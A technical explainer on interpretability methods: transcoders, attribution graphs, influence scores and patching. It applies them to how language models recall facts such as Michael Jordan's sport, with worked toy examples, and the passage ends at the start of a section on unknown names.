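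$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but its loss compares its output with the layer's output rather than with its input $x$. Once the transcoder replaces the layer, the analysis no longer includes the layer's neurons.

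Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes to the residual stream. At the same token position, an earlier feature $i$ contributes this much to a later feature $j$:

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the source feature's activation, $z_i$, depends on the prompt. If the dot product between "Lyon" and "France" is 0.75, then "Lyon" at an activation of 4 contributes 3 to "France", regardless of which other features are active.

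The fixed part can be informative even without a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small with every token in the vocabulary. The best matches included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames. Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, a difference too small to favour either.

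### Features that write to many layers

Models often write the same information several times. In many of them the residual stream grows with depth, and each layer rescales what it reads, so an early signal fades unless later layers strengthen it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, this appears as a chain of nearly identical features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace the chain with one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic based their graphs on it in *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025:

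$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the layer's MLP output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of every earlier one. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

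$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term is the prediction error over all layers. The second penalizes active features. Because tanh levels off at one, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, whereas an L1 penalty keeps rising with activation strength. The factor $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

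On one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from a token to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, CLTs are larger because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

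The choice between a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders matters for claims about where a model looks up a fact. A CLT feature that reads at layer 5 may write mostly to the MLP outputs of layers 10 to 15. A "France" feature at layer 5 of a CLT graph is therefore evidence that the information needed to identify the country was available by that layer, but only weak evidence that the model's own layer 5 MLP added the country. A per-layer transcoder better shows which layer did so, because it has to predict the output of one layer.

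### Making the copy exact on one prompt

A replacement model uses transcoder features in place of all the original model's MLP layers. It only roughly approximates the original because errors in early layers affect all later ones. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

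For a single prompt, researchers can remove the mismatch. They run the original model, record the true output of each MLP layer at each position, and add the difference from the transcoder's prediction as a constant:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$$

Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. It can influence features and the answer, but the graph doesn't show what produced it, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

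Two nonlinearities remain outside the MLP layers. Attention heads calculate their weights from their input vectors, and normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size before it enters a layer. Researchers freeze the attention weights and the divisors at the values they had on this prompt. A head with frozen weights moves information between positions linearly, so the graph includes what attention moved but not why the heads attended where they did. The only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds on the features.

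The result is the local replacement model. Its activations and outputs exactly match the original model's on this prompt, but generally not on others. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoders are, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. A feature that fires at two positions has two nodes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

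$$E_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{s \to t}^{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ combines every frozen route between the two, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. The weight is "virtual" because no single model parameter corresponds to it. For a token or an error node, the node's own vector replaces the activation and decoder vector. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, apart from any constant bias.

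One backward pass from a target yields all the edges into it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders to build graphs for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and at most ten possible next tokens. Building a graph took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

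Attribution graphs have no nodes for attention heads. If a head's weights convert a subject into an attribute, as Geva and colleagues found for a minority of facts, the graph contains a direct edge from a subject feature to the answer, with no attribute feature between them. Such an edge is evidence that this part of the effect does not come from a lookup in the MLP layers.

The following toy graph for the prompt "Lyon is in" has five nodes: the token "Lyon", a "Lyon" feature, a "France" feature, one error node and the answer "France". The other tokens contribute nothing, and all thresholds and biases are zero.

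| Edge | Calculation | Value | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token → "Lyon" | | 4 | 1.00 |
| "Lyon" → "France" | 4 × 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error → "France" | | 1 | 0.25 |
| "France" → answer | 4 × 1.5 | 6 | 0.60 |
| "Lyon" → answer | 4 × 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Error → answer | | −2 | 0.20 |

"Lyon" has a single input of 4, so its activation is 4, and "France" has an activation of 3 + 1 = 4. The answer's score is 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. The edges into the answer run from the position of "Lyon" to the position of "in", so their virtual weights include attention weights. For example, if a head at "in" attends to "Lyon" with a weight of 0.5, and the copied "France" direction would raise the answer's score by 3 per unit of activation with an attention weight of 1, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

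### Influence and the two scores

An edge measures only a direct effect, but the "Lyon" feature affects the answer both directly and through "France". To combine the routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target. These shares form a matrix $A$, with targets as rows and sources as columns. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and the influence matrix adds up the paths of every length:

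$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the toy graph, the row of $B$ for the answer works out as follows:

| Paths to the answer | Token | Error | "Lyon" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge ($A$) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Two edges ($A^2$) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Three edges ($A^3$) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total ($B$) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The 0.45 for "Lyon", for instance, is its 0.75 share of "France" times the 0.60 share that "France" has in the answer.

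Two scores summarise how much of the computation the error nodes hide. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, the replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths that run from tokens to the answer entirely through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. If $b_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the answer and $r_n$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

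$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} b_n}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} b_n + \sum_{\text{errors}} b_n}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n b_n (1 - r_n)}{\sum_n b_n}$$

where the sums for completeness cover the nodes that have inputs. The answer itself gets a weight of 1 here, because the toy graph has only one possible answer.

- The replacement score is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65.
- For completeness, the answer gets 0.80 of its input from features, "France" gets 0.75, and "Lyon" gets all of its input from the token. The score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 1.90 / 2.25, or about 0.84.

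Completeness counts the share of input at each step that doesn't come from error nodes, while the replacement score excludes all influence that enters a path from an error node. The replacement score therefore falls further below completeness as paths get longer. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, the error-free share of the influence is 0.8² = 0.64 over two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 over four. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a CLT and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The effect of path length probably explains much of this difference.

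Neither score distinguishes positive effects from negative ones. The toy error node lowers the answer's score by 2 and raises it by 1.5 through "France", and both effects add to the node's influence. A high score also doesn't mean that people can interpret the features or that the original model uses the same steps.

### Pruning and supernodes

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The usual pruning procedure ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total influence, then does the same for the remaining edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

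The thresholds are arbitrary, and they affect how much a graph explains. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 with a node threshold of 95%, 55 nodes and a score of 0.70 with the default of 80%, and 27 nodes and a score of 0.58 with 70%.

These scores count whatever pruning removes as error. In the toy graph, removing the "Lyon" feature would cut the only route from the token, so the replacement score would fall to zero. The answer would still get 0.6 of its input from "France", but all the input to "France" would count as error. Completeness would be (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0) / 1.6, or about 0.38.

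Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes, mostly by hand. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "NDAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features activate the same later features, so researchers group them into one supernode.

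Feature splitting makes some grouping unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although each prompt had features that promoted the word. A "France" supernode may likewise contain several narrower features, and a prompt about another French city could activate a different subset.

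Grouping also allows selective presentation. Published diagrams usually show the most interesting part of a pruned graph and omit routine parts that the answer still needs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these smaller diagrams. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, does score them. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the two measures give credit only to features that a user has grouped. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it describes the full graph, the pruned graph or the grouped one.

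### Testing a graph by constrained patching

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so it has to be tested in that model. CLT features complicate the test because they write to many layers. Adding a feature's altered output at layers 2 and 3 during an ordinary run could count the same effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already affect what layer 3 writes.

Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, multiplies the feature's activation by some factor, and uses the original run to calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range. The model then runs forward from the end of the range, with those outputs held fixed and the attention patterns frozen. This lets layers after the range respond normally while preventing layers within it from responding.

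Suppose a researcher sets the "Lyon" feature in the toy graph to zero. If the range ends before the layer that computes "France", the graph predicts that "France" will fall from 4 to 1 and the answer's score will fall from 6 to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If the range includes that layer, "France" still contributes 6, and the answer's score falls only to 6 − 2 = 4.

The choice of range therefore affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to obtain. They also usually reversed features instead of setting them to zero, because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Strongly reversing features is more likely than setting them to zero to activate a route that the model does not normally use.

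A direct edge is almost certain to pass such a test, because the same frozen weights determine both the edge and the result. Testing a longer chain is more informative. For example, reducing the "Lyon" feature should reduce the "France" feature, which should in turn weaken the answer. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature, though predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

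An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range as well. It captures knock-on effects there, but errors build up with each recalculation.

### One prompt, not a map of the model's facts

The review by Lindsey and colleagues describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", like a log of the steps a program took on one input. A graph for Lyon can contain the route to "France" on that prompt. It does not establish that the model uses the same route for Marseille, or for Lyon when the question is worded differently. It also omits most of the model's information about Lyon. A feature for French cooking could be active on the name, but pruning would remove it if it had little influence on the answer. Inactive features do not appear at all, even when the answer depends on their being inactive.

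Global weights are the obvious candidate for a general map. For two features at the same position, the part of the virtual weight that bypasses attention is the same on every prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

Listing all of a "Lyon" feature's connections does not reliably reveal facts about Lyon, because millions of features share the residual stream and many pairs that never fire together have large weights by accident. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

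They got more readable lists by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}$$

This filter can rank a tiny weight highly because the two features are often active together. It also misses inhibition, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it. For factual recall, the formula is further limited because it leaves out attention, and therefore every route from the subject token to the end of the prompt.

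Global weights have worked best in arithmetic, where researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no complete list of cases like this for facts, and the nearest substitute is to compare graphs for many related prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say it is still an open question whether models store a fact in one place or redundantly across layers.

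### Open tools and the models they cover

The main open implementation is the software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It builds a graph from a prompt and existing transcoders, then lets the user prune the graph, group its features and intervene on them. It uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching.

Neuronpedia runs the library in a web browser for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-4B. It has also added graphs for Qwen-3-1.7B with a second kind of feature, which represents attention and comes with information on why it attends to a given position. These graphs cover part of what graphs with frozen attention leave out.

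*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library for training new transcoders. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2.

Most models in the following table come from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, as of late 2026. The GPT-2 entry comes from CLT-Forge.

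| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | Per-layer |

Many of the best-known attribution graphs are of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because Haiku is a closed model, outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions on it, but they can look for the same mechanisms in open models.

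## Michael Jordan and basketball: does the lookup split into entity and attribute features?

"Michael Jordan" is a harder case for the MLP-centred picture than "Paris", because neither word of the name determines the answer. Many Michaels play other sports or none, and "Jordan" is also a country. The model has to combine the two words before it can recall anything about the person. The name might then activate an entity feature for the person, like the identity feature for a city, which in turn activates an attribute feature such as "basketball". Or the model might go from the name to the sport with no readable step in between.

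### A circuit for 1,500 athletes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this lookup in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open 32-layer model, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave a worked example about Tiger Woods and golf, then an athlete's name and "plays the sport of". The team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the right sport. Some lucky guesses may have passed this threshold.

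They then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often the right sport still came out on top. Three stages remained:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the pieces of the name at the subject token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the gathered name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads move the sport to the final position.

One head in layer 16 mattered most in the last stage. From its weights, the team derived a linear classifier for the three sports. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier was already about 90% accurate on the vector at layer 6. It lost little accuracy when the input was only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the text requires it.

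The team also replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Combined with the classifier, this gave an accuracy of 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more MLP layers. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 instead made performance collapse. This strongly supports the claim that early MLP layers look up attributes at the subject token, but only for one relation in one model.

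The first stage simplifies further for two-token names, where the input to the lookup is a fixed vector for the first name plus one for the surname. The five MLP layers still produced the right sport from this sum for 86% of athletes in a filtered set.

### Why the neurons could not be read

The Google DeepMind team tried to explain how the five layers turn that sum into a sport, and says it mostly failed. It tested two hypotheses.

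Under the simpler hypothesis, each neuron detects the full names of several athletes and writes everything the model knows about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, another basketball player, would fire when either first name occurs with either surname. It would wrongly fire on "Tim Jordan", but every neuron would cover a different set of athletes, so the errors would average out. Three experiments counted against this:

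- The layers should work independently of each other. In fact, replacing what one MLP layer passes to another with its average damaged performance, especially for layer 2.
- The neurons that matter for Jordan's sport should matter equally for his other facts. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts that are both years.
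- The neurons that write the sport should be the ones that combine the two names. For each athlete, the team measured how much more the sport signal responded to the full name than to its two halves separately. Neurons that combined the names and wrote directly to the layer-16 head accounted for only about 23% of this excess in the median case.

Under the other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", the first few layers scramble each full name into a vector nearly at right angles to all others, so that two Michaels no longer look alike. Later layers then store which vectors go with which sport. If the pure version were true, the early layers would contain no information about sport. But a classifier tested on new athletes scored 50% on the summed name tokens, where guessing would score 33%, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early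 MLP layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. A looser version may be right, but the team found it very hard to falsify.

One neuron, in layer 5, is partly readable. It is more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it partly amplifies a baseball signal that other neurons have already produced, and it also fires on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

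### Two paths to "basketball"

Transcoders offer another way to divide up such a lookup. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer research model, which answers "basketball" with a probability of 65%. After grouping, the graph has two main paths and some direct edges:

| Starting point | Features on the way | Effect on the answer |
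|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | Discussion of basketball | Raises "basketball", lowers "football" |
| "plays" and "sport" | Sport, then "say a sport" | Raises "basketball", "football" and other sports |
| "Michael Jordan" | None | Raises "basketball" |
| "sport/game of" | None | Raises "basketball" |

The lookup splits into entity and attribute features on the path from the name, where features for a person activate features for an attribute. The path from "plays" and "sport" narrows the answer to a type of word and would presumably do the same for any athlete.

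The direct edge from "Michael Jordan" may come from attention heads whose weights map the person to the sport. Or the "Michael Jordan" features may themselves output information about the sport, which the heads only copy. A single feature would then link the name to the attribute, as in a key-value lookup.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other group less. They take this to confirm that the paths run in parallel.

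Part of this result follows from the architecture. "Sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, so suppressing features at "sport" can't affect features at "Jordan". Suppressing the "Jordan" features is a more informative test, because the "sport" features could have depended on who the person was, but mostly did not. However, the experiment held attention patterns fixed, so it would have missed any dependence that works by changing where the heads attend.

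Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect on the answer, so the answer depends at least partly on attribute features and not only on the direct edge from the name. The ablation would have this effect whether those features fire at "Jordan" or at "of", so it does not show that the lookup happens at the subject token. The evidence that it happens there comes mainly from Pythia. The graph also omits inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

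### How the paths add up

*Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, gives a similar account of Pythia 2.8B without using a sparse dictionary. Because the conversion from the residual stream to word scores is almost linear, they could calculate how much each head adds to each word's score, and how much of that comes from the subject and how much from the relation.

On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of the heads that read the subject still substantially boosts "basketball". The heads that read the relation hardly depend on the subject, since replacing the outputs of the strongest of these heads with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average. The MLP layers at the final position also promote many sports without favouring the right one. The "say a sport" features in the Jordan graph appear to have the same effect.

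A made-up example shows why adding such crude signals works. Suppose the subject adds 3 to the score of every word associated with it, the relation adds 3 to the score of every sport, and the model chooses between five words.

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| football | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| tennis | 0 | 3 | 3 |

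The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With the subject's contribution alone, "basketball" ties with "NBA" and "Chicago" at 32% each. With the relation's contribution alone, it ties with "football" and "tennis" at 32% each. With both, "basketball" gets $e^6 / (e^6 + 4e^3)$, or 83%.

This refines the claim that attention moves the requested attribute to the final position. Attention brings the sport, but it also brings unrequested attributes, and the relation adds its own support. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but studied those models only briefly.

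*Relation Before Entity* (2026) presents evidence that the relation reaches the final position before the answer does, as Geva and colleagues had inferred from blocking attention. The experiments copy the vector at the final position from one prompt into another. If the first prompt asks for the language of Japan and the second asks something else about France, the answer "French" means that only the relation has transferred, while "Japanese" means that the specific answer has. At each model's best layer for transferring the relation, 79% to 86% of answers were of the "French" kind and at most 11% were of the "Japanese" kind. The specific answer commonly transferred only in later layers. This order is compatible with simple addition, but also with a relation signal that selects among the subject's attributes.

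### The mixed group of features at "Jordan"

The supernode labelled "Michael Jordan" is much more mixed than its label suggests. According to *Circuit Tracing*, it contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that already detects the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that fire on both "Michael Jordan" and unrelated things. One of these last features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues included such features if they were relevant to the prompt in some way.

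The layer 1 feature is the closest thing in the graph to an entity feature. This model has no MLP in layer 0, so the feature reads the input to the model's first MLP layer and can only combine information from the token embeddings and the earliest attention heads. This shows that one step is enough to recognise this pair of words, but not that the feature fires only on that pair or that all facts about Jordan depend on it.

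The ablation suppressed the whole group, so it can't separate this feature's contribution from that of the celebrity features or the "synergy" feature. The basketball features could depend mainly on one feature specific to Jordan, or on several broader features that all happen to be active on his name. The second possibility would resemble the simpler hypothesis that the Google DeepMind team rejected for Pythia's neurons, but with transcoder features instead of neurons.

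### Why a name cannot lead straight to a sport

There is a mathematical reason to expect some intermediate step, even if not a tidy one. Suppose a feature reads a sum of a first-name term and a surname term. Before its threshold, its input for first name $a$ and surname $b$ is

$$h(a, b) = u(a) + w(b) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Adding up the inputs for two players gives the same total as adding up the inputs for the two names with their surnames exchanged, because both sums contain the same terms:

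$$h(\text{Michael, Jordan}) + h(\text{Tim, Duncan}) = h(\text{Michael, Duncan}) + h(\text{Tim, Jordan})$$

Suppose also that the feature fires when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If it fires on both real players, the left side is greater than $2\theta$. The right side must then be greater than $2\theta$ too, so at least one of its terms exceeds $\theta$, and the feature also fires on "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan" or both.

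For example, let the terms be 1 for "Michael", 2 for "Tim", 3 for "Jordan" and 2 for "Duncan", with $c = 0$ and a threshold of 3.5. The real players' names each give an input of 4, so the feature fires on both. "Michael Duncan" gives 3, which is below the threshold, but "Tim Jordan" gives 5, more than either real name.

*Circuit Tracing* calls this the parallelogram constraint and derives it for addition, where a feature that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Applying it to the Jordan graph's features extends the argument from numbers to names. Google DeepMind had already used the same reasoning about Jordan and Duncan in 2023 to explain why a neuron for a whole sport would need a scrambled version of the name as its input.

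The problem grows quickly with the number of players. If 100 basketball players all have different first names and surnames, there are 9,900 ways to pair one player's first name with another's surname. A "basketball" feature that fires on all 100 players must also fire on at least 4,950 of these mixed names, because it wrongly fires on at least one mixed name for every pair of players.

Adding an entity step removes the problem. In the next table, the "Michael Jordan" feature gets 2 from "Michael" and 2 from "Jordan", the "Tim Duncan" feature gets 2 from "Tim" and 2 from "Duncan", and both features have a threshold of 3. The "basketball" feature adds up the two entity features.

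| Name | "Michael Jordan" feature | "Tim Duncan" feature | "Basketball" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 (input 2) | 0 (input 2) | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 (input 2) | 0 (input 2) | 0 |

Each entity feature fires on only one full name, so it satisfies the constraint. The constraint doesn't apply to the "basketball" feature, because that feature's input is no longer a sum of a first-name term and a surname term.

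The argument shows that a nonlinear step is needed between the words and the sport, but not that this step must use one feature per person. Scrambled vectors would also work, as would features that each fire on several athletes. The argument also assumes an exact sum, which normalisation and changing attention patterns can distort. And a model might get names that almost never occur wrong.

The Google DeepMind team measured how far Pythia's representation of a full name departs from the sum of a first-name part and a surname part. They compared the midpoint of two known names with the midpoint of the same names after swapping surnames. On their scale, 0 means the midpoints coincide, as they would for a pure sum, and 1 means they are as far apart as if the swapped names were arbitrary unknown ones. The outputs of most MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for layers with random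 weights. The residual stream's score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Training has evidently made these layers represent a full name as more than the sum of its parts, which supports an intermediate step of some kind.

### Evidence for an entity step from other models

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of words that span several tokens, suggests how such a step begins. It reports that in twelve models, a few early attention heads send a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, and the next MLP layer combines that signal with the last piece. This matches the layer 1 feature in the Jordan graph. But the result concerns pieces of words rather than full names, and replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average had little effect in the Google DeepMind team's Pythia experiments.

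The best evidence for a feature-like unit that represents an entity comes from raw neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. For each of 200 popular people, places and other subjects, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron with the strongest and steadiest response at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

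Yona and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect recall. Reversing Barack Obama's neuron and tripling its strength reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In another experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many entities, and switched on the neuron for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the correct answer was among the top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

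This looks much more like a separate entity step than the group at "Jordan" does, because a single neuron gives access to several facts about one subject. But the effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other models tested, which did not include Pythia. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of the injected signal separately for each entity, which makes success more likely. Their list assigns one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy, so some of these neurons may detect the last word of a name rather than the entity. Many of the 200 subjects also have one-word names, and the parallelogram argument gives no reason to expect an entity step for those.

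### A table of facts, or one entry?

To show that a model stores athletes in a sparse table, a study would have to find an entity feature for each of many athletes and trace it to an attribute feature shared by players of the same sport. It would also have to show that removing one athlete's entity feature weakens the attribute feature for that athlete and not for others. The Jordan graph supplies one entry of such a table, but its entity side is a mixture. The Pythia study covers 1,500 athletes but has no readable entries. Together they make a split between entity and attribute features plausible, but they do not show that models generally store facts about people this way.

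The closest larger-scale transcoder study is *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025), which used a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B. Birardi and Paulo recorded the activations of each feature in a graph on a few extra prompts and automatically grouped the features by where they fired. They then suppressed the features for one subject, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second subject's answer. Their questions need two steps of recall, such as who founded the company that makes a certain product, and none involve athletes.

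| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | With random features | With the most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

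The labels evidently identify features with the predicted effect for many subjects, though much less reliably for paintings. However, the swaps could change features for the subject, the intermediate step, the answer, or any combination of these, and Birardi and Paulo counted the best result for each pair. A swap can therefore succeed by amplifying features for the answer, even without any link from entity to attribute. By default, Birardi and Paulo also multiplied the target's features by 20, far beyond their normal activity, and they tried other strengths when that failed.

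*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can store facts without using its MLP as a table with an entry for each fact. The vector for each subject is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP selects the attribute that matches the relation. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the number of dimensions these vectors need grows only in proportion to $R \log N$. Experiments on trained transformers found the same arrangement.

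The vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan" can't each hold Jordan's facts, because other people share those names, so a model would have to combine them first. The combined vector could then contain basketball, Chicago and his other attributes all at once, with no separate step from entity to attribute. The direct edge from "Michael Jordan" to the answer is compatible with this, while the path through the basketball features looks more like a second lookup. Blocking the direct edge while keeping the basketball features at their normal strength, and then doing the reverse, would help show how much each path contributes.

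## Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy: features for known and unknown names

A lookup can't retrieve a fact about a person the model has never learned about. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The additive account of the Jordan prompt would predict a guess like this, because "plays the sport of" raises the score of every sport and no fact about Batkin favours one of them. When they asked Haiku, as a chat assistant, which sport he plays, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

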